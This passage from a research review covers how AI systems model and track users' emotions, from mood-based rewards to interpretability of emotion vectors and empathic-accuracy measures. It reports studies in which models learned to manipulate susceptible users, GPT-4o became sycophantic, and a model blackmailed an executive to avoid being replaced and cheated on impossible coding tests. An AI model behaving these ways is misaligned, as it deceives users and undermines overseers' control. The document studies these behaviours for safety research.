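|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with emotion labels only | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
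| Plus sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Plus task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Plus both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With the sentiment reward alone, the Llama model made simulated users happiest but completed the fewest tasks. It also left out or invented more information. Feng and colleagues think a reply can please the simulated user despite such errors. The Phi model, however, completed slightly more tasks with the sentiment reward than without it. A mood reward therefore does not always harm an agent's other work, but it seems hard to predict which models it will harm.

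Feng and colleagues also tested LUSTER with people. Paid online workers carried out booking tasks and then rated how they felt on a five-point scale. The full system averaged 4.22 in 99 valid ratings, and a version without emotion modelling or reinforcement learning averaged 4.05 in 98. Workers said they had got all the information they needed in 91% of cases with the full system and 88% with the other version. Both differences favour the full system, but the paper marks neither as statistically significant. The full system asked clarifying questions in 73% of conversations, compared with 53% for the other version, and ended warmly in 22%, compared with 10%. It apologised only slightly more often. The workers also wrote much shorter messages than the simulated user, which gave the system less information than it had in training.

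These self-reports come from the people who used the system, so they are better evidence about mood than anything available for RLVER. But the workers were pursuing assigned goals and had little reason to care whether the restaurant got booked. The test also left out the version trained on sentiment alone, so it is unclear whether real people would have been as easily pleased by incomplete answers.

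### Criteria that change with the conversation

Huang and colleagues change the reward in another way. A person may want reassurance at first, then help in understanding what happened, and finally a plan, whereas most earlier methods reward the same things throughout. Their method, Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution, writes new criteria before each reply. (Its acronym is CARE, but it has no connection with the treasure-hunt companion of 2006.)

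The criteria for scoring a reply fall under three headings: understanding the person's situation, recognising and accepting their feelings, and helping them move forward. A separate model gives each heading a weight and writes specific criteria under it. A language model then scores the reply on each criterion from 0 to 1, and the reward is the weighted average. For a user facing a possible break-up, the weights were 0.40 for understanding, 0.35 for feelings and 0.25 for moving forward. If a reply averaged 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on the three headings, its reward would be 0.32 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 0.63.

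This reward replaces the one based on the simulated user's mood. The user still takes part in the conversation, but the model is no longer rewarded directly for making the user happier. The criteria come partly from people's preferences. The team collected 2,800 pairs of replies in which most of the three annotators preferred one reply, and rewarded the model that writes the criteria when its criteria led to the same choice. On 166 unseen pairs, its criteria favoured the annotators' choice 59% of the time, tied 12% of the time, and favoured the other reply 29% of the time, so it has learned something about what people prefer, but not much.

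The effect on test scores was nevertheless large. The table shows RLVER's training procedure with the new reward, again starting from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark | 91.4 | 98.9 | 96.5 |
| EQ-Bench 3 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 37.7 |
| EMPA | 95.8 | 83.5 | 38.4 |

Unlike RLVER, the new method improved on the untrained model on every score in every test. Changing the criteria seems to matter more than changing the headings' weights. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, the Sentient score fell from 91.4 to 64.2 when the three headings had equal weight, and to 41.6 when the criteria under them were kept fixed.

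The near-perfect Sentient scores also raise doubts about that test. On EQ-Bench 3 with the same judge, large commercial models scored between 77 and 83, while the small model scored 55.9. So a model can satisfy almost every simulated user and still score well below others on another test of emotional intelligence.

Huang and colleagues also asked 15 annotators with a background in psychology to choose the best of three replies without knowing which system had written each. They chose the new method 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6%, and MICA, a method from earlier in 2026, 23.9%. MICA and RLVER nearly tied here, although MICA had beaten RLVER by 18 to 32 points, depending on the judge, on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses simulated users. These annotators were observers too, and nobody asked the people in the conversations.

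### When real people supply the reward

Using real people's reactions removes the doubt about whether a simulated user resembles a person, but an agent can still learn to please people without understanding them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that such ratings can favour more agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

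OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. Afterwards it said it would test for sycophancy before launches and treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression rather than a measurement.

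A test based on simulated mood might not have helped OpenAI detect sycophancy in the GPT-4o version it withdrew. Zhang and colleagues' score has no separate penalty for flattery, so a model that became more flattering could well have moved up their ranking. They had ranked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o first of 18 models, with a score of 79.9, while the August 2024 version scored 31.8. OpenAI withdrew a different version, and the March version's high score does not show that it was sycophantic.

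In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave good ratings to manipulative or deceptive replies. The models reliably learned to produce such replies. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

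Suppose a harmful reply gains one good rating from each of 2 users in 100 and loses one from each of the other 98. Giving it to everyone loses a net 96 good ratings, but giving it only to the two susceptible users gains 2. The reward therefore favours a model that can tell users apart. Such targeting is also hard to detect, since a spot check of 20 random conversations would have about a two in three chance of including no susceptible user.

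Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of reward can teach, not how often it happens in real products. The models became good at identifying which users would reward a harmful reply, which complicates the idea that a mood reward teaches an agent nothing about people. Huang and colleagues similarly warn that their own method could make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

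Williams and colleagues tried mixing in further safety training and having another language model filter out problematic replies before the model could learn from them. Both safeguards helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler. Feng and colleagues' second reward offers a different kind of protection because it depends on whether a booking meets the user's requirements, however pleased the user is. Emotional support has no outcome that is as easy to check. Asking people a week later whether a conversation had helped might be a better test than asking them as it ends, although an agent that had misled them convincingly could still get a good rating.

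## Do language models have emotional states that follow the user's?

A language model learns a good deal about emotion from predicting human writing, before a mood reward starts to shape its replies. Some researchers have looked inside language models for states that work like emotions. Others have given models distressing text and measured what changed. Even if such states exist, they may not follow the user's feelings, because the model receives only the user's words.

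### Why predicting text can teach emotion

Suppose a language model has to predict how a complaint to an airline continues. A furious customer may threaten to sue, while a disappointed one may ask politely for a refund, so the model will predict better if it can tell from the first few sentences how the writer feels. The same is true of novels, condolence letters and forum arguments. Training rewards better predictions, so it favours models that represent the writer's emotion internally, even though nobody designed them to.

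Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* and add a second step. Developers later train the model to write the part of a helpful assistant, like a character in a novel. They can't specify what this character should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. It may then write an assistant that acts as a worried person would, even though the developers didn't train it to.

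### Finding an emotion inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, studied the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with a list of 171 emotion words.

1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. It had to avoid naming the emotion, so a story about a nervous person might mention pacing or sweaty palms.
2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. These are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer of its network.
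3. They averaged the activations over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
4. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionless dialogues.

Leaving out the last step, the vector for an emotion is

*v* = *m*ₑ − *m*

where *m*ₑ is the average for that emotion and *m* is the average for all of them. As an illustration, suppose an activation had only two numbers. If the fear stories average (5, 2) and all the stories average (3, 3), the fear vector is (2, −1). To see how strongly a new passage matches it, multiply the passage's numbers by the vector's and add the results. A passage at (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 = 7, and one at (1, 4) scores 2 − 4 = −2.

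Researchers can also add the vector to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. Adding (2, −1) to (1, 4) gives (3, 3), which raises the fear score from −2 to 3. Subtracting the vector weakens the emotion.

The vectors' structure resembles the way psychologists describe human emotion. The main dimension along which they vary correlates with people's ratings of valence (0.81), and the next with ratings of arousal (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the emotion words alone might show a similar pattern. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, also found emotion directions inside language models that held across eight datasets in five languages.

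A model's idea of an emotion may still be narrower than people's. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared the two through behaviour, since we can't get an equivalent list of numbers from human brains. Models placed different emotions further apart than people did and allowed less variety within each one. Models from different families also agreed with each other more than groups of people did. A model could therefore have a reasonable idea of grief in general but a poor one of how a particular person grieves.

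### Turning an emotion up or down

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether vectors that match emotional text also affect what the model does. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data or comforting someone, and turned its choices into Elo ratings like those of chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

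The researchers then steered the model in a safety test where it plays a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table shows how often the model tried to blackmail him. The steering strength was 0.05, so the added vector was 5% as large as a typical activation.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
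|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| More "calm" or less "desperate" | 0% |

Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so unpleasant emotions did not always make the model behave worse. The researchers had to use an earlier version of the model because the final one recognised the situation as a test too often to blackmail anyone.

In another experiment, the model had to write programs that passed impossible tests. It cheated in about 5% of runs with "desperate" strongly reduced and about 70% with "desperate" strongly increased. In the researchers' example, the steered model cheated but its writing showed no sign of desperation. An agent's own state can evidently affect its behaviour without showing in the emotions it expresses.

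Steering is an artificial intervention, so it shows that these vectors can affect behavior but not how much they normally do. Some evidence suggests that they also matter without steering. Across six versions of the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active in the versions that produced more blackmail, even before the model had written anything. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels them.

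### Separating the user's emotion from the assistant's

If a user is frightened and a fear vector becomes active, the model might be representing the user's fear or writing the assistant as frightened. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight user messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. The researchers measured the vectors at the end of each message and again just before the reply.

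The activations at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those just before the reply, with a correlation of 0.11. The activations just before the reply were better predictors of its emotional tone (0.87 against 0.59). "Loving" also rose before the reply in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed. Eight messages is a small sample, but the results suggest that the model does more than copy the user's emotion into its answer.

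The team next had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, pointing in almost unrelated directions, for the other party's. Both sets work the same way whether the person or the AI is speaking, and also for two strangers in a story. So the model distinguishes the current speaker from the other party, but the researchers found no emotion vectors reserved for the assistant.

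This arrangement is somewhat like that of earlier agents, which had both a reading of the other's emotion and an emotional state of their own. When the researchers greeted the model with "Hi, Claude" and added the vector for a frightened speaker, the model wrote as if it were frightened. When they added the vector for a frightened *other* speaker, it told the user they were safe. With the vector for an angry other speaker, it apologised. Several of the steered replies were muddled, though, and with the vector for a calm other speaker, the model rambled about people who claim to be "just friends".

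The vectors for the other speaker's emotion also resemble vectors for reactions to that emotion:

| The other speaker's emotion | Similar emotions in the present speaker |
|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry, guilty, docile |
| Afraid | Valiant, vigilant, but also paranoid and afraid |
| Nervous | Impatient, grumpy, irritated |

Much of this looks like reactive empathy, although the fear row includes some shared fear and the responses in the nervous row are not very kind. Across all the emotions, a highly activated state in one speaker tended to go with a calmer one in the other (a correlation of −0.47), while the speakers' valence was almost uncorrelated (0.07). The model may have partly learned the nurse's habit of becoming steadier as a patient becomes more agitated. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the dialogues, so the pattern may partly reflect how it tends to write such conversations.

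### No lasting mood

The emotion vectors mostly represent whatever emotion matters for the next few words, and they can change within a sentence. A person who has just had terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on conversations whose introduction says how one character feels. The character then shows the emotion, hides it, discusses something neutral, writes a story or talks about somebody else. The classifier used the model's activations during that character's lines to pick one of 15 emotions. It was right 39% of the time on neutral topics and 71 to 83% of the time in the other cases, compared with about 7% for guessing.

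The researchers concluded that the classifier behind these scores had probably learned quirks of the artificial conversations rather than a mood that persists beneath them. When they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little recognisable emotion in them. A lasting state could still exist in a form that this method misses.

A language model can track a user's emotions over time without having an emotional state itself. A mechanism called attention lets it use what it computed for earlier tokens when it processes each new one. In one test, a user said their marriage was going really well in one version and really badly in another, then said in identical words that they were planning a big anniversary party. Just before the reply, the model's representation of "happy" was much more active in the version where the marriage was going well. The model had used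 the earlier remark to interpret the later one, which is enough to track the user's emotions as long as it looks up the right remark each time.

### Feelings that the user hides

The team also studied characters who conceal their emotions. In one of their artificial dialogues, a man who has just lost a promotion is privately desperate about medical bills but calmly tells a colleague that the winner deserved it. From such examples, the researchers extracted what they call emotion deflection vectors. They found that these vectors respond to emotions that the context implies but nobody expresses, as when someone who has reason to be angry says "it's okay".

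When they added the one for sadness to a scene about a man whose grandmother had died, he answered an offer of help with "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." So the model has learned that a sad person may say "I'm fine." But the introduction to these dialogues states what the character really feels. A user who types the same words usually provides no introduction, and the text doesn't convey the flat voice that might have revealed their sadness.

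Sofroniew and colleagues think the deflection vectors represent the act of not showing an expected emotion, rather than hidden feelings in the model. When users insulted the assistant, it replied calmly, and "anger deflection" became active while ordinary "anger" did not. The researchers argue that if "anger deflection" were suppressed anger, strengthening it might have increased blackmail, but it made little difference.

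### Can a sad story make a chatbot sad?

Researchers without access to a model's activations can still try to induce a mood and see how the model behaves. *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, a common anxiety questionnaire. The model scored higher than human subjects, and text meant to induce anxiety changed its answers. The text also changed how the model explored its options in a decision task and made it show more bias on tests for prejudices such as racism. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) found that traumatic stories raised the anxiety that GPT-4 reported. Mindfulness exercises then lowered it, though not to its original level.

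Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues at TU Dresden tried this on a larger scale in *Large language models as models of human psychopathology*, published in The Lancet Digital Health in June 2026. They used methods psychologists had validated on people to induce seven states, including fear, anger, sadness and stress, in six models. The models then filled in rating scales about how they felt. The team followed the inductions with either a calming exercise or neutral text, and ran each condition five times.

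The models' reported emotions changed as intended, and the calming exercise reduced them far more than the neutral text did, so the scores did not fall merely because the conversation had moved on. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026), the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea points out that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels even after the exercise. He also considers five runs too few to support some of the more striking percentages. With five runs, each run changes the percentage for a yes-or-no result by 20 points.

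In a further test, the team had GPT-4o complete unfinished sentences after a neutral or sad scenario instead of asking about its feelings. According to the Czech website Volny, three independent raters found more negative endings after the sad scenario. The team ran this test on only one of the six models.

The main objection is that a model may just be continuing the expected script. If a harrowing story is followed by the question "how tense are you?", the most likely next words are those of someone who is tense. After a breathing exercise, the most likely words are those of someone calmer. Aceituno Cea raises this objection and notes that the authors acknowledge it. He considers it more serious because they used GPT-4 to help write the prompts. Alba María Mármol Romero, who researches language technology at the University of Jaén, adds that models tend to infer what an evaluator wants,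 and that small changes in wording can completely change their answers.

The neutral text does not answer the objection, because it suggests a different script from the breathing exercise. The sentence completions are only slightly better evidence, since gloomy endings also fit a conversation that began gloomily. Steering is a cleaner test. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened "desperate" in the blackmail test, they left the emails unchanged, so the text could not have prompted the model to act more desperately.

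Their results also give a reason to distrust questionnaires. Adding an emotion vector made the matching word more likely when they asked the model how it felt, but its full answers often did not mention the emotion. With the "angry" vector added, the model said it was "functioning properly right now". If a model's reports can omit a state that researchers added deliberately, those reports are weak evidence about states that arise in other ways.

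The effects matter even if the script objection is right. A support chatbot that turns gloomier after reading about a trauma affects the user in the same way whether it has an emotional state or is playing a part. But the objection does cast doubt on whether the change would outlast the text that caused it or carry over to an unrelated task.

### Matching the user's tone

Sofroniew and colleagues also examined more than 6,000 transcripts from evaluations of their model. In two examples, the model's replies share some of the user's emotion and add a steadier one. When a user is overexcited to be talking to an AI, "happy" is active during both the user's message and the reply, but "calm" is active only during the reply. When another user says that everything is terrible, both "sad" and "loving" are active during the reply.

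Training the model as an assistant seems to have made it less likely to share a user's high spirits. The researchers gave the model the same prompts before and after that training. When a user called it practically perfect, the earlier version replied that it was flattered, and the later one that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. After the training, "jubilant" and "exuberant" were less active, and "brooding" and "gloomy" were more active.

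The shift was much the same for neutral and emotional prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. This partly supports Li and colleagues, who argue that training on average human preferences gives assistants a uniform emotional style. But the model still responded differently to different prompts, so the training seems to have lowered its overall mood without removing those differences. Steering the model away from "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it less sycophantic but harsher.

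An automated auditing program produced the transcripts behind these case studies, so they don't show how often a model matches the tone of real users. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* likewise used messages written by language models, ranging from raw venting to practical requests, so nobody felt the emotions in those messages.

Logs of real conversations would be better evidence, but they could also be misleading. A chatbot and a user discussing a funeral will both sound sad, even if neither responds to the other. The user may also be adopting the chatbot's tone. Researchers could check this by testing whether a change in the user's tone predicts the chatbot's next message better than a change in the chatbot's tone predicts the user's. Even then, the log would contain only what the user wrote, which may differ from what they felt.

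### Words, scene, character or person

An emotion's activation can follow several things at once, including the danger in a situation and the user's mood. One of Sofroniew and colleagues' test messages separates these two. In it, a user says they feel great because a dose of Tylenol, a common painkiller, has taken away all their pain, and asks for help getting more. The activation for "terrified" was stronger when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, both while the model read the message and just before it replied. The user is cheerful, so the activation followed the danger and not the user's mood. This activation is useful for writing a safe reply, but it would be a mistake to read it as an estimate of how the user feels.

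The assistant's character also influences the activations, as when "loving" rose before all eight replies. None of these experiments compared the activations with the feelings of a real user. However it is trained, a text-only model can follow a person's feelings only as far as the text reveals them. If one person is miserable and another is content, and both type exactly the same conversation, the model computes the same activations for both.

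A better experiment would use people whose words don't match their feelings. Suppose a man asks how much rent one salary can cover, and later writes cheerfully that his divorce came through today. He privately tells the researchers that he is mostly afraid. Each possibility predicts a different vector in this case.

| What the activations follow | Most active vector |
|---|---|
| His words | Happy |
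| The scene, as most people would see it | Sad |
| The assistant's usual character | Loving |
| What he feels | Afraid |

One man could be a coincidence, so the researchers would need many users and could fit an equation such as

*A* = *aW* + *bS* + *cF*

for each emotion. *A* is how active its vector is while the model reads the message, *W* is how strongly the words express the emotion, *S* is how strongly most people would feel it in that situation, and *F* is how strongly the user reports feeling it. Outside readers can rate *W* and *S*, but only the user can supply *F*. If *c* is close to zero, the model follows the words and the scene and adds nothing about the person. If *c* is clearly positive, it has picked up clues such as the question about rent.

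To measure the effect of the character, the researchers could run the same messages again with the model playing someone sarcastic. They could also ask users to report their feelings after every message, to see whether the activations rise and fall with the reported feelings. They could also weaken the vector for a frightened other speaker while the model answers the man. If the model then congratulates him on the divorce without reassuring him, the original reassurance depended on the model representing his fear.

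## How closely do learned systems track what people feel?

Any test of whether an agent tracks people's emotions needs a standard for what they feel. Researchers have used people's private reports, observers' judgments and measurements of the body, and an agent can do well by one standard and badly by another. For example, a man might write cheerfully about his divorce while mostly feeling afraid, which nobody would know without asking him. An agent that labels him cheerful could match observers' judgments but not his own report.

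### What counts as the right answer?

Self-report comes from the only person who has the feeling, and that person remembers what happened last week and can notice a knot in the stomach that no camera would pick up. But people forget, misunderstand the question, or give the answer that makes them look better. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked social media users to label the emotions in their own posts for *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. They suspected that some of the labels were spurious but kept them because no outsider can check what somebody felt.

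Moment-to-moment feelings are also hard to measure. Asking people to rate their mood every few seconds would disrupt most conversations, so researchers often play them a recording afterwards and ask how they felt at each point. By then they know how the conversation turned out, which may affect their ratings.

Random errors in self-reports also limit how well any agent can score. Suppose a person rates the same recording twice, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.81. Even perfect predictions of the true feeling would then correlate at only about 0.9 (the square root of 0.81) with either set.

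Observer labels are easier to collect, and averaging several observers reduces the effect of one person's quirks. Averaging doesn't help with feelings that no observer could see. The labels for CARE, the treasure-hunt companion, had the same weakness.

Bodily signals such as heart rate and skin conductance (which rises with sweating) are hard to fake and can be measured every second. They are better evidence of arousal than of valence, since heart rate rises in both delight and terror. It also rises with physical effort, such as climbing stairs. These signals can support someone's claim to be agitated, but they are a poor reason to contradict someone who says they are happy.

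The right standard depends on the agent's job. A program that coaches people for job interviews should predict what an interviewer will see, so it should be judged against observers' ratings. If a program comforts people, it is better to compare its readings with what those people say they feel, even though those reports contain errors.

### Can a face show what someone feels?

*When You're Smiling* describes the traditional view that each emotion has a core facial expression. On this view, people's faces vary around that expression because, for example, they are suppressing the emotion or following their culture's rules about what to show.

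In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that facial movements do not reliably reveal emotion. For a scowl to be good evidence of anger, people would have to scowl most of the time when they are angry and rarely when they are not. The researchers concluded that the evidence supports neither condition. People also scowl when they are concentrating, and an angry person may cry or smile.

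Suppose someone is angry in 10% of moments, and scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 10% of the others. In 1,000 moments, this person scowls 30 times in anger and 90 times for other reasons. A program that interpreted every scowl as anger would be wrong about three out of four scowls, even though the person is three times as likely to scowl when angry.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* supports Barrett's argument. Actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios, and researchers coded their facial movements. The actors portrayed only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency. Viewers also judged the same faces differently once they had read the scenarios. However, the study shows how actors think an emotion should look, which may differ from how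 it looks when they feel it.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 2,185 evocative videos and participants in North America, Europe and Japan. The average facial reaction to a video very accurately predicted the average feeling it produced. However, individuals' reactions varied a great deal, partly because people felt different things.

Averaging expressions across people makes prediction much easier. Suppose, for example, that each person's expression is the typical feeling about a video plus a personal quirk, and that the quirks have nine times the variance of the typical feelings. One person's expressions would then correlate with the typical feelings at 1/√10, or about 0.32. Averaging 100 people would cut the quirks' variance from 9 to 0.09 times that of the typical feelings, raising the correlation to 1/√1.09, or about 0.96.

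So the two sides disagree less than it seems, because faces can carry a lot of information about how a crowd feels but little about how one member feels. An agent talking to one person has the harder problem, but it can watch for longer and also listen. In *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023) make the related point that people express emotion with moving bodies in particular situations, not just with faces.

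Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, propose that facial movements express appraisals, which are judgments about what is happening, and that observers infer the emotion from those. A furrowed brow, for instance, might express the judgment that something is in the way, which would fit both anger and working on a difficult sum. If so, an agent could learn something useful from a face without being able to name the emotion.

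Many tests of emotion recognition avoid this dispute by using posed faces. eMHIC's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* summarises one in which GPT-4o labelled 86% of the faces correctly, although models often mistook fear for surprise, as people did with the robot NICO. The correct answer in such a test is the expression that the person posed. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, point out that researchers have confused how people react to a face's appearance with how accurately they judge the emotion behind it. Tests with posed faces can measure only reactions to appearance, because there may be no emotion behind the faces.

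### How psychologists measure empathic accuracy

Empathic accuracy is how closely one person's judgment of another's thoughts or feelings matches the other person's own account. The psychologist William Ickes developed a method in which two people are filmed talking and then watch the recording separately. Each writes down what they were thinking and feeling at particular moments, and guesses what the other person wrote.

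*Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* applied this method to romantic partners. Four judges compared each guess with the partner's own entry and gave 2 points for essentially the same content, 1 for similar content and 0 for different content. The score is the percentage of possible points. Someone who guessed two of ten entries correctly and came close on one more would get 5 points out of 20, or 25%. The men averaged about 20% when guessing their partners' thoughts, so it would be unreasonable to expect perfect accuracy from a machine.

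Jamil Zaki and colleagues used a simpler task that records only how positive or negative a person feels. *A moderate dose of alcohol selectively reduces empathic accuracy* describes a typical version.

1. People tell true stories about good or bad experiences on camera.
2. They watch the recordings and turn a dial between 1 (extremely negative) and 9 (extremely positive) to show how they felt.
3. Other participants watch 16 of these clips, each about two minutes long, and use the same dial to show how they think the storyteller felt.
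4. The researchers average both sets of ratings over five-second intervals and calculate one correlation for each clip.

The dial captures changes that a single label for the whole story would miss, but it can't distinguish fear from grief. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* therefore added a second measure. Participants rated how strongly the storyteller had felt each of 12 emotions, and the researchers calculated how far each rating was from the storyteller's own. A perfect match scored 8 points and the largest possible error scored 0. Unlike the correlation, which depends only on the pattern of changes, this measure depends on the level of each emotion.

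### Tracking and calibration in numbers

Suppose a person rates their happiness as 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 over five minutes, and an agent estimates it as 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7. Four statistics measure how well the two sets of ratings agree.

Correlation measures how consistently the readings rise and fall with the reports. It is the covariance (the average product of the two sets' deviations from their own averages) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Here it is 1 because the readings rise and fall in exact proportion to changes in the reports.

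Slope is how much the reading changes, on average, when the report changes by one point. It is the covariance of the readings and reports divided by the variance of the reports. The agent's slope is 0.5, so its reading changes by an average of half a point for each one-point change in the report.

Bias is the average reading minus the average report. Here it is 6 − 5 = +1, so the agent rates the person as happier, on average, than the person reports.

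The concordance coefficient combines all three:

*C* = 2 × cov / (var*ₓ* + var*ᵧ* + (mean*ₓ* − mean*ᵧ*)²)

where *x* stands for the reports and *y* for the readings. The covariance is 1, the variances are 2 and 0.5, and the squared difference between the averages is 1, so *C* = 2 / 3.5, or about 0.57. The agent tracks this person perfectly but is badly calibrated. At the start, when the person is saddest, its reading is two points too high.

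Here are four agents reading the same person.

| Agent | Readings | Correlation | Slope | Bias | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too cheerful and too flat | 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.57 |
| Exaggerating | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Erratic | 4, 3, 5, 7, 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Constant | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exaggerating and erratic agents have the same concordance, but only the exaggerating one would be easy to fix, by halving its deviations from 5. The constant agent has the right average, but its output doesn't change with what people feel. Reporting a single number can hide these differences.

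An agent that tracks mood accurately but late can also score poorly. If someone's mood repeats the sequence 5, 7, 5, 3 and the agent produces the same sequence one step late, the correlation over complete cycles is 0. Researchers can check for this by shifting one series in time against the other.

A correlation within each clip also ignores differences between people. Suppose one person's mood varies between 2 and 4 and another's between 6 and 8, and an agent estimates that both vary between 4 and 6. It could score a perfect correlation of 1 for each person while missing that one feels much worse than the other. None of these numbers take the agent's confidence into account either. To check whether that confidence is justified, researchers can collect all the moments when the agent reported 80% confidence and see whether it was right about 80% of the time.

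### Stories told to a camera

The Stanford Emotional Narratives Dataset was an early attempt to test machines on this kind of task. For *Modeling emotion in complex stories* (2019), Ong, Wu and colleagues asked people to talk, with the experimenter out of the room, about the most positive and most negative events in their lives that they were comfortable sharing. Afterwards, the speakers watched the videos of themselves and rated how they had felt while telling each story.

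The researchers selected 193 clips from 49 people, averaging two and a quarter minutes each, and recruited 700 online observers to rate them. Each clip received about 20 usable sets of ratings. The researchers trained and tested their models on these ratings and left the storytellers' own ratings out of the analysis. They reasoned that storytellers know things a computer cannot, such as how the story will end, and that emotion as others perceive it is arguably the proper target for a computer.

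That choice makes the task fairer to the machine but changes what the score measures. The target was an average that gave more weight to observers who agreed with the others, so an observer who alone noticed that a storyteller was forcing a smile would have counted for less.

The models predicted valence every half second for people who were not in the training data. The table gives their average concordance with observers on the 39 test clips.

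| Who or what made the ratings | Concordance |
|---|---|
| One human observer, compared with the others | 0.50 |
| Neural network with a memory, using the transcript | 0.40 |
| Simpler model that treats each moment separately | 0.08 |

The network's score did not differ significantly from the human score (*p* = 0.07), but with so few clips this is weak evidence that the two were equal. The network's results also varied much more from clip to clip (standard deviation 0.32, against 0.12 for people), partly because each human figure is an average over about 20 observers.

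On a separate set of 40 clips that the researchers used to tune the network, it scored highest with the transcript alone (0.38), compared with 0.12 for facial movements, 0.10 for the sound of the voice and 0.14 for all three together. Faces and voices may still have contained useful information that a network trained on 114 clips could not learn to use.

### Language models against people's own accounts

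Language models have since become much better at this. *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared the empathic accuracy of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with that of 127 students. The models read transcripts of people telling emotional stories from their own lives, while the students either read the same transcripts or watched the videos. The models were at least as accurate as the students on both positive and negative emotions, and even the students who watched the videos had no overall advantage.

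This is the best evidence that a model can match human strangers at judging what someone feels. But it applies to people who set out to explain an emotional event. They put a lot of their feelings into words, which gives a model much more information than a flat "I'm fine" would.

Li, Zhou and colleagues used harder material, 729 social media posts by 123 people. These people labelled their own posts, choosing all the emotions each one expressed from a list of 27, or "neutral". Six other people also labelled each post. Three were similar to its author in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

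| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Precision is the share of the emotions a labeller chose that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's emotions that the labeller found. The models had higher recall than people did, but their precision was no higher. For grief, sadness and curiosity, people similar to the author did at least as well as the models.

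Everyone did best when the post named the feeling, for instance with the word "happy". They often failed on posts like one briefly introducing a pet dove, which the owner had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. The writers labelled what their posts expressed, so even these labels are an indirect measure of what they felt.

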